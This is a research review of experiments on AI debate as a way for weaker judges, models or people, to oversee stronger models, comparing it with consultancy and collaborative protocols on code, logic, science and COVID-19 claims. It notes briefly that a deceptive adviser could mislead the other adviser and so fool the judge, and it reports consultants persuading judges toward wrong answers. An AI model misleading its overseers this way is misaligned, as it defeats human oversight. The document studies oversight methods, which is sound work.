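Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict either lowered accuracy or made no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that reasons in its own words ignores the better reasoning in the transcript. This may be specific to the models of that time, which lacked the extensive reasoning training of later models. Showing the judge six examples of judged questions did not significantly improve accuracy either, and with the longer prompt Gemma 7B failed to give usable answers to debates on three of the tasks.

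Given these checks, a small change to the format is unlikely to have restored debate's advantage on closed questions. Changes to the models, such as training the debaters or the judge, might still have done so.

### Questions about images

The image result in the 2024 study is hard to interpret because Pro 1.5 judged debates between copies of itself. If we interpret it as Kenton and colleagues interpret their closed tasks, it gives little evidence about how a weaker party could supervise a stronger one.

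Later work on MMMU changed what the judge could see. Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, used a "blind" judge, a language model that could not take images as input. The debaters were four vision-language models with about seven billion parameters each. When two of these models disagreed on a question from MMMU or either of two other image benchmarks, each defended its own answer for two rounds. Each debater also wrote a description of the image, and the judge checked the arguments against the descriptions. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, one model defended its own answer while the judge questioned it.

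Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy, but the gain depended on the model. In matches involving Molmo-O, the weakest of the four, accuracy was 46.5% after consultancy and 59.3% after debate. In matches involving Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest, it was 59.9% and 60.5%. An opponent helps most when the adviser is often wrong, and Molmo-O alone had answered only 30.7% of the disputed questions correctly, compared with 55.0% for Qwen2.5-VL.

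The contrast with the earlier MMMU result suggests that debate helps when the judge cannot see the picture, but the two experiments differ in other ways. Adhikari and Lapata did not measure how well the blind judge answered alone, so their experiment compares debate with consultancy but not with direct answering. Their judge had 32 billion parameters and had been trained specially for reasoning, so it could probably reason better than the debaters, though it could not see the picture. The descriptions were also a weaker safeguard than certified quotations. The judge could notice when a debater contradicted its own description, but if a debater described a red valve as blue and argued consistently from that, only the opponent could object.

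Even a judge that receives the image may make little use of it. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) cites tests in which adding the image raised accuracy by less than 5% on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark for judges of image-related answers. The judges could often choose from the text alone, and tended to prefer the more informative answer even when the image contradicted it. *MJ1* (2026) reports that frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 chose correctly only 70% to 76% of the time on a newer benchmark of the same kind, and that judges of images lagged behind judges of text.

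Judge and debaters may therefore not have the same information even when they all receive the same image. A debater may help the judge notice a detail it had overlooked, such as the second label on the horizontal axis, or mislead it with a detailed but false description. Both effects could be present in the unclear result on MMMU, and overall accuracy cannot separate them.

### Whether there is anything left to retrieve

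The simplest explanation for debate's weaker results on shared-input tasks is that the judge already has everything the debaters could show it. If so, the choice of debater should matter less when nothing is hidden. Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters of varying strength, from Gemma 7B to Pro 1.5 with four drafts, in one-round debates judged by Pro 1.5. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on the hidden-passage tasks. On closed questions, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness, and the judge's accuracy varied less with the choice of debater.

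The judge's mistakes also differ between the two kinds of task. In the QuALITY debates of Khan and colleagues, most wrong verdicts came after the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations. Kenton and colleagues read 24 closed-question debates that Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 on logic puzzles and 12 on TruthfulQA. Better evidence would have prevented few of these mistakes. On the puzzles, the judge's logical errors caused 11 of the 12 mistakes, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. On TruthfulQA, six of the 12 questions were ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer had found a reading that made it look right. Only one of the 12 TruthfulQA mistakes depended on a fact that the judge could not check without an outside source.

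But GPT-3.5 did gain from debate on closed questions, where there was no text to retrieve. It presumably learned something from a stronger model's knowledge or reasoning. In a loose sense the debaters still retrieved information for it, but from their training instead of a document. No tool can mark claims from training as verified, so the judge has to test them against its own knowledge. Khan and colleagues expected this difficulty and suggested that debates in other fields would need their own kind of evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

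Giving debaters a tool can create a gap between them and the judge even when both see the full question. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) describes debates and consultancies on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models arguing, some of them with a calculator. A debater with a calculator can be certain of a product that the judge would have to work out. This gap is in computation, so a patient judge could close it without being shown anything new, unlike the gap created by hiding a story from the judge.

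### The strength of the judge

Kenton and colleagues attribute their closed-question results to the strength of the judges. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Pro 1.5 had no stronger adviser to learn from. They consider GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 the most informative cases, and conclude that debate helps slightly or not at all when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not too weak.

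This is plausible, but the study can't establish it. The debaters were always Pro 1.5, so a stronger judge was both better at reading arguments and closer to the debaters in capability. Carro and colleagues also held the debater constant and varied only the judge. The evidence for a best range in the middle also comes from two judges of about equal ability, only one of which showed a significant gain. When Kenton and colleagues varied the debaters instead, in the one-round debates, a stronger debater made little difference on closed questions.

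Jiang and colleagues tested more knowledgeable debaters, pairing GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, on GPQA and two other sets of expert-level questions. No participant had a text that the others couldn't see. They kept only questions on which the two models disagreed and one of them was right. Averaged over all conditions, the judges scored 19.6% alone and 49.2% after a debate.

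Most of that apparent gain comes from the experiment's design. A judge answering alone had to choose among all the options, while a judge who read the debate knew that two strong models had narrowed them to two. Guessing at random between those two would have scored 50%. After reading a debate, the judge scored about the same as that on average, and below the 64.6% it could have scored by always siding with the better of the two models. When the judge instead read arguments that the two models had written independently, it scored 57.0%.

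The average combines judges with different results. On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 63.9% after debates between the first pair and 69.2% after debates between the second, while Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model, scored 50.0% and 46.8%. So a moderately capable judge could learn something from debate about hard science even when it saw the same material as the debaters, but a weaker one could not tell which debater was right. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a harder set of questions, even GPT-4o-mini scored 34.7% and 32.6%, which is worse than it would have done by guessing between the two debaters' answers.

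Jiang and colleagues' alternative lets the two models change their answers and try to agree, and it raised average accuracy to 62.1%. It beat debate by the most with the weakest judges and did slightly worse than debate with stronger ones, which again suggests that debate is harder to judge. The alternative leaves the judge with little to do. When the two models agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy was nearly the same as theirs.

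*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also found that, in debates about TruthfulQA questions, the judge's performance rose with its general ability, while the debaters' success stayed flat as they became more capable. This doesn't show that debate helps stronger judges more, because they also know more of the answers before the debate starts. For code and logic tasks, Elasky and colleagues say that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims.

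### Judges trained to answer questions

The judge models may also have been trained mainly to answer questions rather than to judge debates. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers choose training methods partly by how well models do on benchmarks, which consist mostly of direct questions, and that users mostly ask direct questions too. Few training examples have a model decide which of two speakers defending opposite answers is right. A model may therefore perform near the top of its ability when answering a question directly but well below it when judging a debate about the same question.

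One of their measurements supports this. Judges often favoured an answer because of its position, a sign that they were not following the argument very well, and they did so more in debates than under the other protocols.

Khan and colleagues found that training or examples can improve some judges. They trained GPT-3.5 on 569 examples from the human debates of Michael and colleagues to give only the letter of the correct answer, and it became about as accurate a judge as Claude 2.1. Training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning made it worse. Showing GPT-4-Turbo four judged debates raised its accuracy by about six percentage points, but GPT-3.5 got no benefit from examples. All these debates were about QuALITY stories, so the results show that some models can learn to weigh quotations from a hidden text, but not whether a model can learn to judge an argument it can barely follow,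 such as one about thermodynamics.

Lack of practice alone cannot explain the difference between task types, because the judges were equally unpractised when the text was hidden, and debate still helped most of them. It could explain the difference when combined with the fact that debaters have nothing to retrieve for the judge on closed questions. Suppose reading a debate lowers a judge's accuracy by five points through distraction and misplaced trust. The judge would still gain 20 points on a hidden-passage task if the quotations add 25, but would lose two on a closed question if the debaters' arguments add only three. If this is what happened, training the judge on debates about closed questions should remove much of the loss, although a fair comparison would require equal training in direct answering.

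## Mathematics, code and logic problems with stronger models

Two of the closed tasks in the 2024 comparison by Kenton and colleagues require reasoning but almost no outside knowledge. A judge can in principle check the answers by working through them, so these tasks show what advisers add when the judge already has the material and facts it needs.

### School mathematics and synthetic logic

GSM8KQA builds on about 8,500 word problems from school mathematics. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.0 write 32 short Python solutions for each problem and ran them. The correct option is a program that produces the right answer, and the wrong option is one that produces something else. PrOntoQA consists of artificial logic puzzles. Each lists statements such as "Fae is a cat" and asks whether a conclusion such as "Fae is not herbivorous" follows. The correct option is a chain of reasoning that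 comes with the puzzle. The researchers made the wrong option by swapping "is" and "is not" in that chain.

Kenton and colleagues plotted judge accuracy for each task but tested significance only for groups of tasks. If a judge is right on 90% of a task's 128 questions, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus five points, so a single task could not reliably show a gain of two or three points.

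Easy problems also leave an adviser little to add. Suppose a judge working alone is right on a share *a* of the problems, and that a debate leads it to correct a share *c* of its mistakes and to abandon a share *s* of its right answers. Its accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *as*.

Debate makes a judge that is right 60% of the time more accurate if *c*, the share of its wrong answers that debate corrects, is more than 1.5 times *s*, the share of its right answers that debate turns wrong. For a judge that is right 95% of the time, *c* has to be more than 19 times *s*, so a debate that corrects half of the wrong answers still lowers accuracy if it turns 3% of the right answers wrong.

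Both tasks are probably among the easier ones for a capable judge. A program for a school problem is easy to trace, and a reversed step in PrOntoQA contradicts a statement in the puzzle. A judge that still makes mistakes may be unable to use good advice. In most of the PrOntoQA mistakes that Kenton and colleagues read, for example, the judge's own logic failed.

### Five pairs of models on harder problems

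A better test needs problems that strong models often get wrong and whose answers a program can check. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a companion post to their paper, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that their models had mastered several older sets of logic and coding problems. They chose 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+, where a solution must pass hidden tests, and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and must produce a new grid that is correct in every cell.

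Elasky and colleagues paired a stronger model, which played both proposer and critic, with a weaker judge. The critic first assessed the proposer's solution and was free to agree with it. Both then wrote two rounds of speeches, simultaneously in each round, before the judge ruled.

The main baseline is open consultancy, in which only the proposer speaks, for two rounds. In another condition, the judge sees only the problem and the proposed solution, which is the nearest equivalent here to the judge deciding alone. Elasky and colleagues also had each judge solve the problems from scratch, but only to measure the problems' difficulty.

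### Macro-F1

Elasky and colleagues score the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for incorrect ones. For one class of answers, F1 is

2*h* / (2*h* + *f* + *m*),

where *h* is the number of answers that the judge correctly puts in the class, *f* the number it wrongly puts there, and *m* the number it misses.

Macro-F1 rises sharply when a judge catches some of the incorrect solutions. If 75 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge that approves all 100 is right 75% of the time. Its F1 is 0.86 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.43. A second judge approves 65 of the 75 correct solutions and rejects 15 of the 25 incorrect ones. It is right 80% of the time, only five points more, but its F1 scores are 0.87 and 0.60, and its macro-F1 is 0.73.

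### Gains on three pairs and none on two

The table's first two columns of figures give the share of problems each model solved by itself, and the other columns give macro-F1. The critic's score is calculated from the counts of its right and wrong assessments.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Judge, bare answer | Critic | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
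| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

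Debate beat open consultancy by 14.0 points for the larger Qwen pair, 14.0 for Gemini and 15.7 for Opus. The differences for gpt-oss (1.4 points) and the smaller Qwen pair (−0.2) were not significant, though the experiment could have missed a true gain of up to three to five points for these two pairs.

The gain came mostly from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash approved a wrong solution in 18.3% of all cases under consultancy and 8.3% under debate. The rate fell from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus 4.5 and from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen pair's judge. The share of cases in which a judge rejected a correct solution changed by less than three percentage points for all three.

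A lone adviser had a different effect on the ARC puzzles. When Opus 4.5 judged from the grid alone, it rejected a correct solution in 21.0% of cases, presumably because it could not find the rule. The proposer's explanation cut this to 2.5%, but it also made wrong solutions more convincing, and wrong approvals rose from 16.0% to 27.7%.

Part of the 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair came from the wording of the judge's instructions. The original prompt instructed the judge to distrust the proposer's defence of its code and construct its own check, and the judge sometimes invented bugs in correct programs. With a simpler prompt, consultancy's score rose from 0.69 to 0.77 while debate's barely changed, and the gain shrank to 7.3 points, which was still significant. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more robust estimate, so they give the range of gains as 7 to 16 points. They did not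 rerun the ARC pairs with the simpler prompt, so the gains there could be inflated too.

Extra computation does not seem to explain the result. When the judge read arguments from two independent consultants, each defending its own program, macro-F1 rose by an insignificant two points for the larger Qwen pair and fell by almost six for the smaller pair.

### The gap between critic and judge

Elasky and colleagues say there is a "usable advantage" when both the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does with only the bare answer, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

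The table supports the first part. The critic scores 12 to 20 points higher than the unaided judge on the three pairs where debate helped. The two score almost the same on the smaller Qwen pair. For gpt-oss, the critic scores about six points lower by these counts, which Elasky and colleagues describe as slightly negative.

The gap in solving ability between the stronger model and its judge does not separate the pairs where debate helped from those where it failed. Debate helped with the larger Qwen model, which leads its judge by 8.5 points in problems solved, but had no effect with the larger gpt-oss model, which leads its judge by 8.7. The judge's own solving ability does not separate the pairs either. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one ARC puzzle in eight but gained a great deal from debate, because checking a proposed grid against the examples is easier than producing one. Elasky and colleagues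 also compared how well each stronger model checks solutions with how well it writes them. In all five pairs, including the two where debate failed, the stronger model was better at checking.

To narrow the capability gap, Elasky and colleagues also gave the programming transcripts of the larger Qwen pair to a stronger judge, the same 122-billion-parameter model that had written them. Shown only the answer, this judge had a macro-F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.66 for the original judge. Macro-F1 with debate stayed at 0.84, and debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. With the simpler prompt, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The stronger judge did no better with debate than the original, which suggests that the quality of the critic limited the result.

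### Whether the judge checks the critic

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' written verdicts and record whether each judge had done its own checking, such as tracing a program or testing a rule against the examples. The three judges that gained had done so in 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts in full debates. The gpt-oss judge had checked in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, 31% in debates, and 16% when it saw only the critic's opening assessment. The smaller Qwen judge's figures, in the same order, were 67%, 53% and 25%.

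Two programming problems show the difference. In one, the task is to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted totals as low as *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the Qwen judge traced the program on the sample inputs, which all worked, and approved it. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried the program on a three-node tree of its own and found that it failed.

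In the other problem, the program gave the wrong output for an input of zero, and the critic named that input. The gpt-oss judge then wrote a table showing a special rule for zero that the program did not have, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

The evidence on checking is weaker than the evidence on the gap. No human confirmed the model's ratings, and one of the rated judges belongs to the same model family as the rater. Checking also looks less important in the companion post, where Elasky and colleagues report that the larger Qwen pair's judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. They conclude that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to verify the solution themselves.

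Those two accounts are hard to reconcile. Part of the fall in recall can be explained without assuming that judges copy critics, because critics go wrong on harder problems, where judges would struggle anyway. But on the three successful pairs, the judges' scores in debates were within about three points of the critics', which is also what copying a good critic would produce. A judge can write out a check and still take its result from the critic.

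The experiment also cannot show that both parts of the condition are necessary, because the three pairs with a better critic were the same three whose judges kept checking. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs can support a hypothesis but not establish a law, and that they cannot cleanly separate the gap from broader differences in capability. Their caution is warranted because a measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successful pairs above the other two one time in ten, and they examined more than one measure.

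They suggest that before relying on debate, a developer could test the condition by labeling a small sample of answers and comparing the critic with the unaided judge. The developer would then use debate only where the critic is clearly better. This is practical where someone can label the sample reliably, which is hardest in the fields where people most want help.

### One critique does the work

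Rebuttals brought no measurable benefit. For the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems whether they read the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's first assessment. For the smaller Qwen pair, the rebuttals changed 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection, but macro-F1 did not improve.

The shorter form also uses far fewer tokens. For the larger Qwen pair, it took about 31,000 tokens per problem, compared with about 60,000 for a full debate, not counting the original solution. Elasky and colleagues limit the finding to judging finished answers, because rebuttals might still be useful when models train on the verdicts.

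Even so, a single critique may not be safe to trust, because critics wrongly endorsed the solution in 7% to 20% of cases. They objected to correct solutions in less than 2% of ARC cases and 3% to 11% of programming cases. Elasky and colleagues attribute this difference to how easily a judge can see through a false objection. In ARC, a made-up rule has to fit several example grids, whereas a faulty trace through a program looks plausible to anyone who does not run the code.

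### Answer keys and the mathematics results

All of these scores depend on the answer key, and critics are good at finding its faults. In earlier work on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, the same researchers found that judges approved 90% of the solutions labelled wrong after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. They traced this to errors in the benchmark. One task, for example, described a range of dates as inclusive, so 1 to 10 January should give ten days, but the test accepted only nine. A review by language models flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

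Debate did badly on the benchmark that was dropped, so the successes on the others call for some caution. But the complaint about the labels seems sound, because the review independently found nine of ten faults that users had already publicly reported.

Mathematics raised a related problem. In pilot debates, a critic sometimes endorsed a solution after checking only the final number, even though an essential step in the proof was unjustified. An answer key that lists final numbers counts such an endorsement as correct. The paper therefore left mathematics out of its main results. The June 2026 post added three sets of competition problems, after the researchers improved the labels of one set. The figures are again macro-F1.

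| Stronger model / judge | Bare answer | Open consultancy | Critic's opening only | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairs as successes because debate beat consultancy significantly for both, bringing the total to five successes in eight combinations of pair and task. The gpt-oss pair gained in mathematics but not in programming, so the outcome for the same pair of models can change with the task.

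How much debate appears to help depends on the baseline. In all three rows, consultancy scored 7 to 11 points below the bare answer. Elasky and colleagues say, based on reading transcripts, that a consultant's speeches lead weaker judges to agree with wrong solutions. Much of debate's advantage over consultancy in mathematics therefore comes from consultancy making judges do worse than they would with the bare answer. Full debate scored five points higher than the bare answer for the larger Qwen pair, the same for gpt-oss, and five points lower for the smaller Qwen pair. The post does not report significance tests for these comparisons.

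Debate's successes in code and logic are more convincing. On each of the three pairs where it beat consultancy, debate scored 15 to 19 points above the bare answer. These are shared-input tasks, so debate can improve a judge's verdicts considerably even when the debaters have no hidden text to quote.

### Is it still a debate?

A commenter on the post, whom Elasky and colleagues call Julian, objected that the protocol is not an adversarial debate and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning that the judge gets a second opinion from a stronger model. He argued that oversight research needs to test what happens when the AI systems have opposing aims, and that otherwise it only compares ways of arranging prompts.

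Elasky and colleagues accept that their protocol is collaborative. They argue that it is the fairest comparison with open consultancy because neither protocol forces a model to argue for something it rejects. They want to train models on both the collaborative and zero-sum forms. In their planned scheme, the proposer and critic would compete for reward when they disagree, receive nothing when they agree and are right, and both lose when they agree and are wrong.

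Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that their test of critic against judge does not translate cleanly to debates with assigned positions. A critic that must always object gives the judge no label to copy, but one that is free to agree does, and its skill as a classifier then carries over directly to the verdict. The experiments also used critics with no reason to deceive, so they do not test the case for adversarial debate, which is that it should work when a model would benefit from deceiving the judge.

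The same commenter questioned macro-F1, which favours judges that approve and reject in more equal numbers. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge that approves half of them at random scores 0.50, while one that approves 90% at random scores about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so debate could score higher even if the judges were guessing under both protocols.

In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated what guessing would score at the observed approval rates. For the larger Qwen pair on programming problems, guessing would score 0.498 with debate and 0.487 with consultancy. The gap between these is about one point, but the observed gap was 14. They also computed Youden's J, which is the share of correct solutions approved plus the share of incorrect ones rejected, minus one. Guessing gives a J of zero at any approval rate. By this measure, debate still beat consultancy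 significantly in all five successful cases.

The reported gains in plain judge accuracy are smaller than those in macro-F1. On code, debate raised accuracy by 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair. In mathematics, it raised accuracy by 5.0 points for gpt-oss and only 2.5 for the larger Qwen pair, whose macro-F1 had risen by 15.5. Debate helps on both measures, but mistaking macro-F1 for accuracy would make the benefit look about six times as large in that last case.

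Another commenter pointed out that every judge came from the same model family as its critic. Such models may be unusually good at interpreting each other's arguments, or they may share blind spots that a critic from another family would expose. Elasky and colleagues think shared blind spots are more likely to matter, and said they would test pairs from different families.

### Letting the advisers settle it

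Jiang and colleagues tested an alternative even less like adversarial debate, in which the advisers try to agree. Their tasks were multiple-choice questions instead of programs or grids, and some of the questions came from SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate disciplines. The judge again saw everything the advisers saw.

Two models start with different answers. At each turn, each model reads the other's last argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns.

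Jiang and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to explain why collaboration should suit weak judges. Let *q* be the chance that the judge picks the right answer when the two AI models still disagree. In a debate they always disagree, so the judge's accuracy is *q*, which is close to one half for a very weak judge. In the collaborative version, the judge almost always accepts whatever the models agree on. If *q* is the same in both protocols, collaboration is more accurate whenever the models' agreed answers are right more often than *q*. A stronger judge has a higher *q*, so debate should catch up.

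The results fit this account. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the advisers, collaboration led by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, while debate led by about three points with stronger ones. The two advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases.

Collaboration beat debate by 13 points on average, but its lead was much larger with one pair of advisers than with the other. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, collaboration scored 67.6%, 21 points above debate and slightly above the 64.9% the better model scored alone. With GPT-4o and Claude, it scored 56.5%, only four points above debate and well below the 64.4% the better model scored alone. GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of the moves that Jiang and colleagues classified. It went from wrong to right in half of the classified moves and from right to wrong in 36%.

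Jiang and colleagues also reran the comparison on samples in which each adviser was right about half the time, to check whether the results depended on one adviser being stronger. Collaboration still beat debate in 11 of 12 conditions. It therefore works better than debate for weak judges on these questions, provided the advisers follow their instructions and reason in good faith, as Jiang and colleagues explicitly assume. An adviser trying to mislead the judge would only have to persuade the other adviser, and the judge would then read a discussion that ends in agreement on the wrong answer.

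## Human judges on unfamiliar factual claims

Kenton and colleagues, Elasky and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues used language models as judges in their shared-input experiments. A model's training data usually includes something about the topic of a science question, whereas a person may never have heard of it. A debate can then supply facts the person lacks, even when no text is hidden from them. Debate might therefore beat direct answering with human judges on questions where it does not with model judges.

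### Ten technical topics

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten developments in science and technology, such as mirror molecules, exascale computing and images of black holes. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the government banned them, constraining an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then decided the flights were not viable. The true statements came from specialist sources, but no experts in these fields checked the pairs.

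The experiment had 507 participants, recruited online and divided among five conditions. They first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built an aircraft that flies faster than sound. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They were instructed not to look anything up.

In the main debate condition, the judge read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with at most 100 words per speech, and then chose again. In assigned consultancy, the judge questioned one copy over three rounds. Each debater had to argue from the general belief behind its statement, so a debater for the false statement about American policy had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft existed. This rule kept the two sides from converging, but it also made some arguments for false statements easy to attack. In one debate, the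 opponent pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). It did not change significantly among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Confidence rose more in the consultant group, from 57 to 73, than in the debate group, from 58 to 68.

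Another 89 people read a debate about one pair of statements and then answered a question about a different pair on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because this group's accuracy was within a percentage point of the main debate group's. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the benefit could be much smaller on the new question.

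### Whether debate beat consultancy

The results section reports no direct test of the difference between debate and consultancy with human judges. Without one, a significant rise in one group and no significant change in the other do not show that the groups differ. The section describes random assignment of people to subtopics, but not to protocols.

The groups also began ten points apart. In the debate group, the 45 of 92 people who held the false general belief chose the true specific statement 20% of the time before the debate. In the consultancy group, the 32 of 80 who held the false belief were right 37.5% of the time. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that judges with lower initial accuracy have more room to improve.

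In a rough test using the published counts, accuracy changed by 18.8 points more in the debate group than in the consultancy group, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 36 points. This only narrowly favours debate, and the test ignores differences in starting accuracy.

Two more groups provide a better comparison. They also read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing the question with other people or with two language models. After they read the debate, their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group (127 people) and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other (105 people), but neither gain was significant. Together, these 232 people began at 51.3%, the same level as the consultancy group, and reached 59.1%.

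Combining all three debate groups lowers the gain from 16 points to 10. Debate's advantage over consultancy is then about 13 points, with an interval from −3 to 28. Debate probably helped these judges more than an assigned consultant did, but the interval includes zero, so the result is not conclusive.

People who talked with one another became more confident but not more accurate, with accuracy going from 63.0% to 62.2%. Combining separate verdicts looks more useful. The researchers formed artificial groups of three from people who had read the same debate, and the accuracy of the majority verdict rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

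### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied people with strong opinions about COVID-19. They selected 121 claims about the disease that researchers had already checked against scientific articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They surveyed 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

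Each judge called a claim true or false, went through three rounds with either GPT-4o debaters or an assigned GPT-4o consultant, and then judged the claim again. Judges could ask questions in both protocols. In the 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% before the rounds to 70.1% after them. In the 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The ten-point difference in final accuracy was significant.

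Debate's lead was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 4.7 points among sceptics, and the smaller lead was not significant. Rahman and colleagues tested the difference between the two leads directly, and it could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.13), so this does not establish that debate helps the two groups differently. Before any advice, both groups were roughly 60% accurate, so a person's general views on the pandemic did little to predict how well they would judge a specific claim.

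The order of the protocols and the selection of judges favour debate or complicate the comparison. All 68 judges did the consultancies, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their initial accuracy was less than two points higher, so they did not know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

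The advisers could also cite sources that the judges could not see. For each claim, the researchers collected web pages, including unreliable ones that supported the false side, and had GPT-4o expand the search snippets into longer passages. The judges saw only the advisers' arguments. This makes the study closer to a hidden-passage task than the study on technical topics was, although it lacks the check on quotations that protected judges in the QuALITY debates.

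### Keeping right answers

The published figures from both studies show how many wrong answers each protocol corrected and how many right answers it led people to abandon. The debate row for technical topics includes all three groups.

| Claims and protocol | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Technical topics, debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Technical topics, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
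| COVID-19, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges keeping right answers more often. It did not correct a larger share of wrong answers in either study. A consultant arguing for a false answer can talk judges out of a correct belief, while in a debate the opposing debater defends that belief.

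The result therefore depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. In the COVID-19 study, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the correct answer and 37% when it argued for the wrong one. Judges who responded the same way to an open consultant would match debate's 70% accuracy if the consultant chose the correct answer on about 70% of claims. Neither study tested open consultancy with people. Their results support debate over a consultant that is wrong half the time and over the judge's own first answer.

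Debate also made people's confidence more realistic in the COVID-19 study. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After consultancy, people scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time.

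### Model judges on the technical topics

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. The results are more varied than the claim in their title that weaker AI models do not correct their judgments through debate. The table compares five commercial models that judged without instructions about what to believe with the people in the three debate groups.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
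|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.5% | 58.6% | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain was significant (*p* = 0.044). Sonnet 4's loss was not significant (*p* = 0.068), and its accuracy also fell under consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6% (*p* = 0.041). Its final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two protocols.

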